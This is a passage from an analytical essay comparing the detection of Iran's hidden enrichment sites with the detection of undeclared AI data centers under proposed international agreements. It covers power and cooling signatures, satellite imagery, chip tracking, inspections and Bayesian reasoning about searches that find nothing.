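Schiff wants any new agreement to require Iran to declare the centrifuges it has made since 2021, and to give inspectors access to production sites, procurement records and Pickaxe Mountain. The June 2026 memorandum allowed 60 days to negotiate such an agreement, but the war resumed within three weeks. Even with full access, inspectors would have to count and tag rotors and bellows one by one and compare them with records that the strikes have probably damaged, and some of the people who could have explained those records are dead. Schiff thinks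 even a fully cooperative Iranian government might be unable to give a complete account of its program.

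## What would reveal a hidden AI data center

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized chips that train AI models or run them for users. Researchers often measure its size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Agreements that would require states to declare these sites are still only proposals. If one took effect, inspectors would have to find what a state had left out of its declarations, as the IAEA had to in Iran.

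A large AI site would be harder to overlook than Fordow, because it uses far more electricity and gives off far more heat. But many ordinary industrial sites do too, so outsiders could easily see the site without knowing what it was. And if the operators removed the chips, they would leave no trace like the uranium dust at Kalaye Electric.

### Electricity and heat

A reasonable working figure for the power draw of a data center with 100,000 H100 chips is about 130 megawatts (MW). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates about 6 MW for a data center with 5,000 H100s, which scales up to 120 MW for 100,000. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, and a whole data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Those figures give 140 MW. *Tracking Hyperscale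 AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, lists 200,000 chips and 300 MW for Colossus, the AI company xAI's data center in Memphis, or 150 MW for every 100,000 chips.

For Fordow's 3,000 first-generation centrifuges to draw that much, each would have to use about 43 kilowatts, enough to supply 40 American homes by the household figure that Scher and Thiergart use. The machine is a tube about 2 meters tall with a rotor 10.5 centimeters across, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*, and the rotor spins in a vacuum with little drag. If each machine and its share of the pumps and cooling used as much power as one home, the plant would draw 3.3 megawatts, one-fortieth of what the chips need. The one-home figure is assumed and almost certainly too high, so the real gap is probably wider.

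Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, which the operators have to remove. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents fit into about 2,000 square meters and draw about 10 MW, or 5 kW per square meter. Removing that much heat usually takes cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building this size. A centrifuge plant has no comparable sign. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do.

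The advantage shrinks as chips and algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that computing per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. At those rates, the work of our 130 MW site would take about 51 MW after two years with better chips alone, and less than 6 MW with better algorithms as well. Centrifuges improved more slowly, but Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* similarly warned that more powerful centrifuges would let Iran use smaller sites that are easier to hide.

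But the amount of uranium in a bomb stays roughly the same, while the leading AI developers keep using more computing power. The site needed to reproduce an older model gets smaller each year, but a state that wanted to keep up with the leaders would still need a very large one.

### Supplies, staff and traces

The special metals in Iran's first centrifuges are rare in ordinary trade, so an order for them could be suspicious in itself. But once Iran had the metals, it could make thousands of centrifuges at home.

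The situation is nearly reversed for AI chips. Very few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. But the finished chips are ordinary merchandise. Our 100,000 chips would be about 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million AI chips in the world, by the count Koopmanschap and Barten use. An order for them would surprise nobody, so investigators would have to follow the chips after the sale.

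The comparison is less clear for staff. Many people can run a data center, so hiring them attracts less attention than hiring centrifuge specialists. Researchers who can train a leading model are much scarcer, and two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would monitor where these researchers work.

The biggest disadvantage for inspectors is that a hidden data center would leave less evidence of its use than an enrichment site. At Kalaye, telltale uranium particles remained after Iran removed the machines and renovated the building. An emptied data center might still have heavy cabling and cooling pipes, which would show that it once held a lot of computers but not what they did. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests requiring chips to keep activity logs that inspectors can read, but that would take new rules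 for hardware, and inspectors would still need physical access to the chips. The product is also harder to find, because a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy, while enriched uranium is a material that inspectors can weigh.

### What satellite images have shown

FAS followed the construction of one data center and identified the equipment at another. The first is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the company Khazna is building 20 halls of 5 MW each. In May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, an image showed two fenced yards with vehicles, materials and temporary storage units. Nothing in the image pointed to a data center, so an analyst would have needed another source to know what was being built, as the Americans probably did with the first excavations at Natanz.

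Once the project was public, the images helped check the company's claims. On 21 April 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and in August the eastern end of the main building was still bare foundation. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as FAS acknowledges. Khazna also first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 for the first phase, which fits the images much better.

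The location of Colossus was already known, so the FAS analyst could concentrate on the equipment. The local utility had published a satellite picture marked with the capacities of two substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. A third substation was about as big as the larger of these, so the analyst estimated its capacity at 150 MW too. That matches the extra 150 MW the utility said it would supply, but it is a weak test because the utility had announced the figure five months before the satellite took the image in the study. Photographs taken from an aircraft in the spring of 2025 were more revealing, showing 35 gas turbines at the site, although xAI had permission for only 15, according to FAS. After complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and by October a satellite image showed 12.

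Epoch AI estimates a data center's power from such pictures. Its analysts identify and count the cooling units, then calculate how much heat they could remove. For Colossus, they estimated between 200 and 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. That range is too wide to use for counting chips, but it is enough to distinguish a giant site from a modest one. FAS calls the approach rigorous, but its analyst had worked on Epoch AI's project, so its assessment is not independent.

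Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is the site that most resembles a hidden one, because the company publishes relatively little about it. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. The roofs in the West and South zones have many cooling towers, while those in the North zone have few or none. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, and so need more cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore concluded that the AI chips were probably in the West and South zones, where four finished buildings had enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment.

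The images also suggested that three of the four buildings were running. Satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so a turning fan appears with colored fringes. Cottier and Bye saw these fringes on several cooling towers, along with what looked like water vapor above at least one.

Estimating the number of chips required information that satellites could not supply. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies the buildings' capacity by a reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent, which gives 170 MW for the three that are running. Huawei's documents indicate what kind of servers it uses, and estimates of its sales suggest which chips it would have had available. The result is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. The top of the range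 is almost four times the bottom even with these documents, which a state hiding a site would not publish.

Useful evidence can also arrive late, as it did at Horinger. Crews began clearing land for all three zones in October 2023, after an official ceremony, and the first AI building was running by June 2025. The cooling equipment distinguished the AI buildings from the others, and workers install it near the end of construction. In June 2025, one building in the South zone had its shell but not its cooling. For most of the construction period, an outsider could have known that something big was being built but not that it was for AI.

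### Telling AI computing from other industry

At Horinger, the analysts could compare buildings on a campus they already knew belonged to a technology company. Finding an unknown site in a whole country is much harder. FAS says ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to this because even a very large data center may look too generic. A warehouse can have the same footprint and flat roof. Some of Amazon's data centers show no clear cooling equipment, and small ones may be inside existing office or industrial buildings.

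Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about large sites. They cite a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. But this success rate doesn't account for false alarms. If a country has 10,000 big industrial buildings and the program wrongly flags 1 percent of them, investigators get 100 false leads along with the real one. Four small data centers are also too few to show at what size the program starts to fail.

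Electricity records would narrow the search, if the utility cooperated. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data center's demand hardly changes. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also have steady demand. The closest match is a cryptocurrency mine, which is also a hall full of chips running day and night. The US government has identified 137 of these mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW.

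Even a building known to be a data center may not be used for AI. Scher and Thiergart cited an estimate that more than 80 percent of data center electricity went to work other than AI in 2024. That share has surely fallen since, but many data centers still store files, process payments or run government networks.

Heat-sensing satellites could help somewhat. SatVu launched one in March 2026 that can make out details of about 3.5 meters, fine enough to show which part of a building is warm. FAS proposes trying such images on data centers but has not done so. The images would improve estimates of how much heat a building gives off, but heat alone would not distinguish a data center from the smelter, which is also hot.

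### Counting chips

Because data centers are hard to find from the outside, Scher and Thiergart prefer to start by tracking the chips. Their proposal resembles the centrifuge accounting that inspectors in Iran lost the ability to do in 2021. Inspectors would record each chip at the factory, follow it to a declared data center, and check periodically that it is still there. They would then subtract the chips they can see, and those that owners have verifiably destroyed, from the total that factories have made. The remainder is the most that could be at a hidden site. Recording chips at the factory is manageable because fewer than 20 factories make the relevant ones.

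Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Suppose a state has moved 100,000 of the world's 20.2 million chips to a secret site. If inspectors choose 600 chips at random from a complete list and ask to see each one, the chance that at least one is missing is about 95 percent (1 − 0.995^600). This works only if the list is complete and inspectors have access to every owner. Even then, one missing chip would prove little, since some chips also break or get lost.

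No such list exists for the chips that companies have already sold. The nearest thing is a set of estimates by Epoch AI, from which Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures:

| AI chips | Number |
|---|---|
| Total | 20.2 million |
| Traced to a particular owner | 15.7 million |
| Attributed to China, without a particular owner | 1.12 million |
| Held by smaller companies or by unknown owners | 3.36 million |
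| At sites that Epoch AI has identified | about 3 million (15 percent) |

Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips as well, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat a single cluster of all those untraced chips as a rough upper bound on what could be hidden.

The bound is very rough. The step from 4.5 million to one million is a judgment with no calculation behind it. The underlying figures come from company disclosures and analysts' estimates and record who owns the chips, not who uses them, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. They also don't show where the chips are. A company could keep some of its publicly known chips at a secret site, so strictly speaking the bound should include the traced chips too.

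The table's Chinese figure is also puzzling because it is lower than Huawei's sales alone, which Cottier and Bye put at about 1.5 million units of its two main AI chips by March 2026. The counts may have different cutoff dates, or some Chinese companies may be among the traced owners. Koopmanschap and Barten may also be counting H100-equivalents and calling them chips.

A cluster of a million chips would be hard to hide, because a million H100s would draw about 1,300 MW, the output of a large nuclear reactor. Electricity therefore sets a lower practical limit on the size of a hidden cluster than the chip count does, at least at a single site.

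Under an AI agreement, inspectors would also have to check what declared chips are used for, much as inspectors at Natanz watched for undeclared enrichment in declared centrifuges. A data center with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours available each day. Scher and Thiergart would have the operator keep a register of its work and inspectors repeat parts of it as a check. If the verified jobs account for nearly all of the chip-hours, too few remain for a large secret project. Much of the technology for doing this without exposing trade secrets does not exist yet.

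### How detection weakens as sites get smaller

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well each method would work for data centers of different sizes. The table lists the main physical signs at three of those sizes. It uses their rounded power figures, which are slightly below the 130 MW estimate.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
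| 100,000 | About 100 MW | A large site with heavy power and cooling equipment | The biggest data centers and heavy industry |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers of at least this power, plus factories and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Ordinary air-cooled chillers | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers, plus hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |

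They conclude that outsiders could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was trying to hide them. Below that size, satellites and power records quickly become less useful. They think a site of 100,000 would be difficult but not impossible to hide deliberately, and they do not rule out hidden sites between 10,000 and 100,000.

The figure of 10,000 depends mostly on Clymer's program, as the authors admit, and they did not study concealment in depth. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, because they have better satellites than the public does and sources that no academic paper can assess. But the finding that larger sites are easier to detect is convincing, because a building with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling equipment that few others of its size have, while one with 1,000 does not.

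The smallest site worth finding depends on what an agreement prohibits. One proposal would place even groups of 16 H100 chips under monitoring. Satellites could not detect sites that small, so enforcement would depend almost entirely on tracking the chips.

### Insiders, records and inspections

Six of the eight proposals would use satellites to look for hidden sites, and five would protect whistleblowers. Two include no method for finding hidden sites.

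Baker and colleagues rely more on human sources than on satellite images. Three of their six largely independent "layers" of verification are whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence, and satellite images are only a supplement. This fits what happened at Fordow, where images showed that Iran was digging and inside information explained why. The three layers need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective any of them would be.

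Whistleblowers have a good record in finance. Wasil and colleagues describe an American program that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information leads to. Three people shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, which paid $415 million to settle. The American government wanted those people to come forward and could protect them, but someone who reports a secret state project is informing on the government that controls the police. Iran executed Alireza Akbari, whom it accused of spying for Britain.

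A leak becomes much more likely as more people know about a site. If each insider had a 1 in 1,000 chance of talking in any given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one talked would be 39 percent a year with 500 insiders and 5 percent with 50. The figures are invented, and real people influence each other, but they show why large sites are more exposed to leaks as well as to satellites.

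Interviews depend on reaching the right people and noticing when they lie. The IAEA asked to speak to Fordow's designers in 2009 and made little progress. Intelligence agencies can act without permission, but other governments may be unable to check what the agencies report, as with Israel's claim about the centrifuges at Pickaxe Mountain.

Supplier records would be important evidence, because even a state with its own engineers will usually have to buy chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest searching customs data for imports that exceed what a country's declared data centers could use. Banks could report unusual payments for AI hardware. The United States' Blue Lantern program already checks, before and after shipment, whether buyers of American defense equipment are who they say they are. A similar program for chips could reveal that a shipment had been diverted, but, as with Iran's purchases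 in the 1990s, it might not reveal where the goods ended up.

Inspectors would then have to visit the suspected site. Several of the proposals include challenge inspections, which inspectors can demand at short notice when they suspect a violation, as does the treaty that bans chemical weapons. The visit could be simple at an AI site. If chips have unique identifiers, inspectors can compare those in the racks with the register, and any rack of unregistered chips is a violation. Speed would matter more than it did in Iran, because a former AI site might hold no evidence after six months. Inspectors waited almost that long to take samples at Kalaye and still found uranium.

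Inspections can't replace the search, because a challenge inspection is useful only when other evidence has already pointed to a specific building. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. At that pace, a team would need between 19 and 74 years to visit every data center above 10 MW once, by the table's estimates. Some data centers also run classified government networks, where no state will want foreign inspectors.

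### Uncounted chips, scattered sites and tunnels

Tracking chips from the factory can miss those that smugglers divert after the sale or that a state makes itself. China is the obvious example of a state making its own. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing capacity as Nvidia. Smuggling parts would not close the gap. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

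But a state can fill one building with chips without matching Nvidia. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by March 2026, and each is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 132,000 of them, or 15 percent of those sold. China could therefore equip such a site from its own production, and foreign inspectors would learn of it from the factories only if China let them in.

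A state can avoid the chip count by making its own chips, but these use more electricity, so the building is bigger, hotter and harder to hide. At Horinger, chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s use 170 MW. At the same efficiency, the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would use 210 MW before cooling, well above the 130 MW that a site with that many H100s needs in total.

Computing can also be spread out. A centrifuge plant could be divided too, but the operators would have to move uranium between the parts. Data centers can exchange results over cables, and Google has already trained models across several sites. Scher and Thiergart expect training across distant sites to become viable, at least for some developers. Their main reason for tracking chips instead of buildings is that each site might then be too small to stand out. But spreading the work out would not reduce the number of missing chips,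 and it would probably involve more buildings and more contractors and staff who might talk.

A state might also build underground, as Iran did. Rock would hide the halls, so analysts could no longer identify the site from its roof. Building underground would not reduce the heat, and removing 130 MW from inside a mountain is a much bigger engineering problem than removing the 3 MW or less that Fordow would have produced. Koopmanschap and Barten note that seismic sensors can detect vibration from underground machinery. The sensors have to be close to the site, so they could help confirm a suspicion about a particular mountain but not search a whole country for hidden sites.

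## What a search that finds nothing proves

If inspectors search a country for an undeclared AI data center and find nothing, either the country has no such site or the search missed it. To judge which is more likely, we need to know how often such searches find sites that exist, and whether they find them in time. Natanz and Fordow offer some evidence on both.

### How long detection took

| | Natanz | Fordow |
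|---|---|---|
| Construction starts | 2000 | 2002, then again in 2006; Iran dates the enrichment plant to 2007 |
| First suspicion | Around the end of 2001 | 2006 |
| Purpose known to foreign agencies | Probably by mid-2002 | 2008, with high confidence in early 2009 |
| Public | August 2002 | September 2009 |
| First uranium in the centrifuges | June 2003 (pilot plant), February 2007 (main plant) | December 2011 |
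| Construction to purpose known | About 2 years | 2 to 3 years from 2006, or 6 to 7 from 2002 |
| Public to first uranium | 10 months (pilot plant), 4.5 years (main plant) | Just over 2 years |

Both sites became public before Iran enriched any uranium there. At Natanz, Iran tested a single centrifuge in June 2003, and IAEA (2011) reports that the pilot plant began operating in October. At Fordow, Iran began feeding uranium into the centrifuges on 14 December 2011, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran still not cooperating with IAEA*.

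Outsiders found the sites in time largely because Iran built slowly. Iran took more than five years from 2006 to get Fordow running, so foreign agencies could spend three years working out what the site was for. They were too late at Kalaye Electric, where engineers first put UF6 into a centrifuge in 1999, three years before the exiles named the company.

AI companies build much faster. Elon Musk said his company built Colossus, with its 100,000 chips, in 122 days, Fortune (2024) reported. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, crews began clearing land for that site in February 2025, and a first cluster equivalent to 278,000 H100s was running less than eight months later. These projects were unusually fast, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Reaching 1,000 MW can take longer, from 1 to 3.6 years at the sites covered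 by Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

If outsiders had taken two years to recognize Colossus 2, as they did with Natanz, it would already have been running for 16 months. That could be long enough to train a model and copy it elsewhere. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach about AI, Daley (2026) argues that detection at that stage provides information but no warning. Its heat would probably make a big AI site quicker to recognize than Natanz, but recognition would have to be much quicker to give warning.

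### How much a failed search should lower suspicion

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how likely a country is to have a hidden site after a search finds nothing. In an invented example, 20 of 100 equally suspicious countries have a hidden site, so the chance for any one of them is 20 percent before anyone searches. If a search has a 70 percent chance of finding a site that exists, searching all 100 countries would find about 14 of the 20 sites and miss 6. It would also find nothing in the 80 countries without a site. Of the 86 countries where the search found nothing, 6 have a site, or about 7 percent.

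A weaker search, with a 30 percent chance of finding a site that exists, misses 14 of the 20 sites. If it finds nothing, the chance that a site exists is still 14 in 94, or about 15 percent, not much below the original 20 percent.

Real searches also produce false alarms. If the 70 percent search wrongly reports a site in 10 percent of the countries without one, it gives 8 false alarms along with the 14 real discoveries, so about 64 percent of its alarms are correct. With the same false-alarm rate, the weaker search would give 8 false alarms and only 6 real discoveries, so most of its alarms would be wrong.

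Repeating the search helps only if the second attempt can catch what the first one missed. Two independent searches, each with a 70 percent chance of finding a site, would together miss 9 percent of sites, which cuts the remaining chance that a hidden site exists to about 2 percent. But if both rely on the same satellite images and the site is in an ordinary-looking warehouse, the second search adds almost nothing.

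The chance of success is also hard to estimate from sites that nobody tried to hide. Epoch AI's database covers 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says its researchers find sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts. A state with a secret site would try to keep it out of all of these, so the 44 percent figure can't be used as the chance of finding a hidden site.

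People can also think a search so unlikely to succeed that finding nothing could not reassure them. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies believed that the country was still pursuing banned weapons, though it had suspended its programs by 1996. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman write in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the agencies' conclusion relied almost entirely on presumption, because they expected Iraq to hide its work well enough to leave no direct evidence. If a search has no chance of succeeding, its failure gives no reason to change an estimate in either direction. A 20 percent suspicion stays at 20 percent, and anyone who is nearly certain after the search must have been nearly certain before it.

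### Two readings of the Iranian cases

On an optimistic reading, Natanz and Fordow show that large secret projects leak through many independent channels. Iran's purchases and the excavation pointed to Natanz, and somebody knew about the quarrel with the governor's office in Kashan. At Fordow, the channels were the anti-aircraft battery, the digging, the British source and the computers that the Americans reportedly broke into. Together, such channels can be reliable even if each one is not. If five independent channels each have a 30 percent chance of revealing a site, the chance that at least one does is 83 percent (1 − 0.7^5). If the probability that a secret site existed was 20 percent before the search, finding nothing would then reduce it to about 4 percent.

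Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds some support for this beyond Iran. He reviewed the monitoring of three kinds of nuclear agreement: nonproliferation treaties, limits on American and Soviet or Russian weapons, and test bans. The strongest widely used monitoring system for each kind has had no known major failure, and these systems caught the few known attempts at serious violations.

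A few cases can't show how reliably a system catches cheaters. A system that catches only half of them would still catch three out of three one time in eight, and violations that nobody noticed aren't counted. The Iranian cases also don't test the strongest nonproliferation system, because Iran was not applying the Additional Protocol when Natanz or Fordow became public.

A skeptic could say that the sites we know about are a biased sample, found late and partly by luck. Baker also reports that the IAEA's older system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared plants. Iraq hid parts of its nuclear program and most of its biological weapons program for years after the 1991 Gulf War, even with inspectors in the country. Coe and Vaynman say these were discovered only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

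The channels may also be less independent than they look. The exiles may have learned of Natanz from a government that had already found it. At Fordow, most published accounts suggest that agencies learned the site's purpose from one British source. If five apparent channels all depend on one, the search's chance of success falls back to 30 percent, and a failed search still leaves a 15 percent chance that a hidden site exists.

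The role of luck only partly supports the skeptics. Nobody could have predicted that particular family dispute, but in a project with hundreds of insiders, many unlikely events could happen, and the optimistic reading requires only some of them to occur.

Evidence that outsiders obtain later, without having searched for a particular site, could help show whether the optimists are right. They probably are if archives and defectors rarely reveal a large plant that foreign agencies had missed. The Iraqi program uncovered after the 1991 war is evidence against them. The archive that Israel seized in Tehran supports them slightly, because the enrichment plant in the Al Ghadir papers appears to be Fordow, which governments had exposed years before. That support is limited, though, because Israel chose which papers to show.

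If foreign agencies knew about the Isfahan plant before Iran announced it in June 2025, that would support the optimists. If they first heard of it from Iran, the skeptics would have another example like the centrifuge hall at Yongbyon. Declassified American records on Natanz would show whether the purchases and the images separately led analysts there or one informant told them where to look.

Researchers could test their methods for finding AI sites without waiting for archives to open. Two teams could search the same region without sharing results. Suppose one finds 50 data centers and the other finds 40, with 20 on both lists. The second team found 40 percent of the first team's sites, so its own 40 sites are probably about 40 percent of the total. That suggests the region has about 100 data centers, 70 of which the teams found between them. The estimate would be too low if some sites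 were hidden well enough to escape both teams, but it would still be better than a guess.

The optimistic reading fits Natanz well, because the plant was huge and Iran had to buy so much for it. It fits Fordow less well, because the site's purpose was hard to establish without an insider. There may be fewer ways to detect an AI project than there were for either plant. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programs, because chips and data centers are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few chips. The paper suggests adding other ways to detect it, such as watching payments for chip rentals and running sting operations to catch researchers willing to join a secret project. Baker and colleagues would also ask suppliers of other specialized data center parts for their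 records. They still expect that outsiders would struggle to find a site that was underwater or otherwise hidden and had strong security.

### Why states limit access

A state could make a search far more likely to succeed by letting inspectors go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman explain why states seldom agree to this. In their model, one state promises not to arm and another monitors it. Cheating costs the first state an amount k and produces a new weapon in any given period with probability λ. If it doesn't, monitors notice the attempt with probability τ. A finished weapon also gives the cheater away, so the total chance of exposure is λ + τ(1 − λ). If we ignore the discount on future gains, the state will keep its promise only if

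(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

S is the total the two states save by having a deal, which is the most that could go toward rewarding compliance. G is how much better off the cheater is with the new weapon than if caught and punished.

With invented values of 0.2 for λ, 0.4 for k and 2 for S, monitors must notice at least 75 percent of attempts if G is 10, but only 25 percent if G is 6. Monitoring that is more than adequate for a minor weapon can therefore be inadequate for a decisive one. This matters for AI because people disagree about whether a lead would be decisive.

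The monitored state also has a limit on how much access it can safely give. Inspectors may learn things that would help the monitoring state attack or win an arms race, and with enough access, that state would gain more by using the information than by keeping the deal. If one side needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely give, no deal is possible.

Coe and Vaynman think Iraq obstructed weapons inspections to protect Saddam Hussein, and that American officials took the obstruction as a sign that it had weapons to hide. Inspectors wanted to enter Saddam's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to question the office that had concealed the weapons programs. That office also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

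Coe and Vaynman believe that complete access would have satisfied Washington. They point out that the Iraq Survey Group later searched the whole country at modest cost. But the group did so after an invasion had removed Saddam, the outcome he had feared inspections would lead to. Iraq was also not fully honest, since it planned to resume the programs once sanctions ended.

Negotiators have sometimes found ways around the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile facilities anytime and anywhere, then realized that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles provided for narrower inspections. American experts devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was banned without revealing the design of the missiles that were allowed.

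Coe and Vaynman describe the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as covering reactors and centrifuge plants closely but leaving out military bases, where inspectors might have gathered targeting information. Iran has more reason to worry about revealing such information now that Israel and the United States have bombed its declared plants, so it may not want to tell inspectors where the Isfahan plant is, regardless of what is inside.

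Daley applies the argument to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each side would declare in advance any AI training run above a certain size, and a joint body would compare records of chip use with chip inventories. To check that a run stayed below the limit, monitors might want to see how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are working on. But those chips may also serve intelligence agencies or the military. The monitors could learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power and how a leading company organizes its research.

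Daley expects fear of spying and doubt about compliance to reinforce each other. A state that fears spying restricts what monitors see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the fear of spying worse. AI could speed this up, because better analysis extracts more secrets from the same records. Daley concludes, "We will not prove the negative." He recommends designing the monitoring so that the inspected state can check what inspectors collected and kept, though he says it is conjecture that this would work against a determined government.

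Daley plausibly warns that better monitoring can make agreement harder, but the history is mixed. Coe and Vaynman say satellites made the first US-Soviet limits on long-range missiles possible, and the missile sensor made inspections more acceptable. Baker is also more hopeful. Nearly all states have told inspectors where their nuclear energy plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Better technology helps when inspectors can use it to answer a narrow question, as they did with the sensor. An AI system that combines power, hiring and chip records would be much harder to limit in this way.

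How much doubt to accept is also a political decision, which better instruments would not settle. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgments. Similarly, Bayes' rule can show that a search that finds nothing leaves a 7 percent chance of a hidden site, but governments have to decide whether that is low enough.

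### Evidence that governments cannot show

An intelligence agency that has found a site may still be unable to prove it in public. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to reveal violations but hold back to protect the sources and methods that uncovered them. This fits Washington's public silence about Natanz, and the mole hunt Iran reportedly began in 2009 suggests the worry was justified.

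For people outside the agency, hearing nothing is weaker evidence that no site exists than a failed search is, because the agency may find a site and not announce it. Suppose an agency has a 70 percent chance of finding a site that exists and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of announcing it. The public then has only a 35 percent chance of hearing about the site. If the starting suspicion is 20 percent, hearing nothing lowers it to about 14 percent, while knowing from inside the agency that the search found nothing lowers it to about 7 percent. Anyone following the news in 2008 would have had no sign that the CIA had been watching Fordow for two years.

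An accusation without published evidence is also hard to judge, because its value depends on how often the accuser is wrong. If the false-alarm rate in the earlier example were 30 percent instead of 10, only 37 percent of alarms would point to a real site. The accused state also can't rebut documents it hasn't seen. Iran had called the documents on its alleged weapons work forgeries, and in November 2009 the IAEA said it would be helpful if the governments that supplied them let it share more of them with Iran.

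Carnegie and Carson's solution is an international organization that can receive secret evidence, analyze it and act on it without exposing the source. The IAEA did this at Fordow and gave the public a result it could believe without trusting the CIA. This was possible only because Iran let the inspectors in.

*International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton 2014) points out that sharing secrets with inspectors has its own risks. A leak could expose a source, and inspectors who rely on one government's intelligence may look like its agents. Secrecy can also weaken trust among an inspection organization's members. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2012 that many member states were not kept informed as the IAEA turned from routine inspections to looking for clandestine work.

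### What an honest state could do

A denial alone is almost no evidence that a state has no hidden site, because a state with one would also deny it. Iran's denials became even less credible as it admitted to more. In June 2003 it said it had no sites left to declare. Four months later it admitted to a laser enrichment plant, but still left out the P-2 centrifuge.

In the fall of 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it had no other undeclared nuclear plants in operation or under construction. The agency had already said that the late declaration of Fordow reduced its confidence that there were no others. Iran's denial did not cover plants that it had decided to build but had not started, and within weeks it announced plans for ten.

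If such a history raises the starting suspicion from 20 to 50 percent, the search with a 70 percent chance of success leaves suspicion at 23 percent when it finds nothing, instead of 7 percent. An honest government that inherits this record needs a much better search to earn the same trust.

A state that knows it will lose trust by admitting a hidden site may prefer to keep quiet. An AI agreement could reduce this problem by letting states declare existing sites without penalty for a limited time at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing computing capacity to come under monitoring through declarations of this kind. If inspectors then tracked every new chip, the hidden stock could not grow, and they would only need to find what a state had left out of its initial declaration.

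After that, an honest state should offer what a cheating state would find hard to provide. It could let inspectors choose their own routes, as American inspectors partly did at Kumchang-ri, or hand over original design drawings, as the IAEA asked Iran to do for Fordow.

Some evidence has to exist before anyone becomes suspicious. A state that failed to record its AI chips could end up like Iran, which may no longer be able to account for its centrifuges even if it wants to. Baker recommends starting with a limited monitoring system that can expand quickly, since all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. If a dispute arose, a state that joined early would have years of checked records to show.

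Even an honest state will have rooms it doesn't want foreigners to enter. It would do better to propose another way to check them, as the missile negotiators did with their sensor, than to refuse as Iraq did and leave others to guess why.
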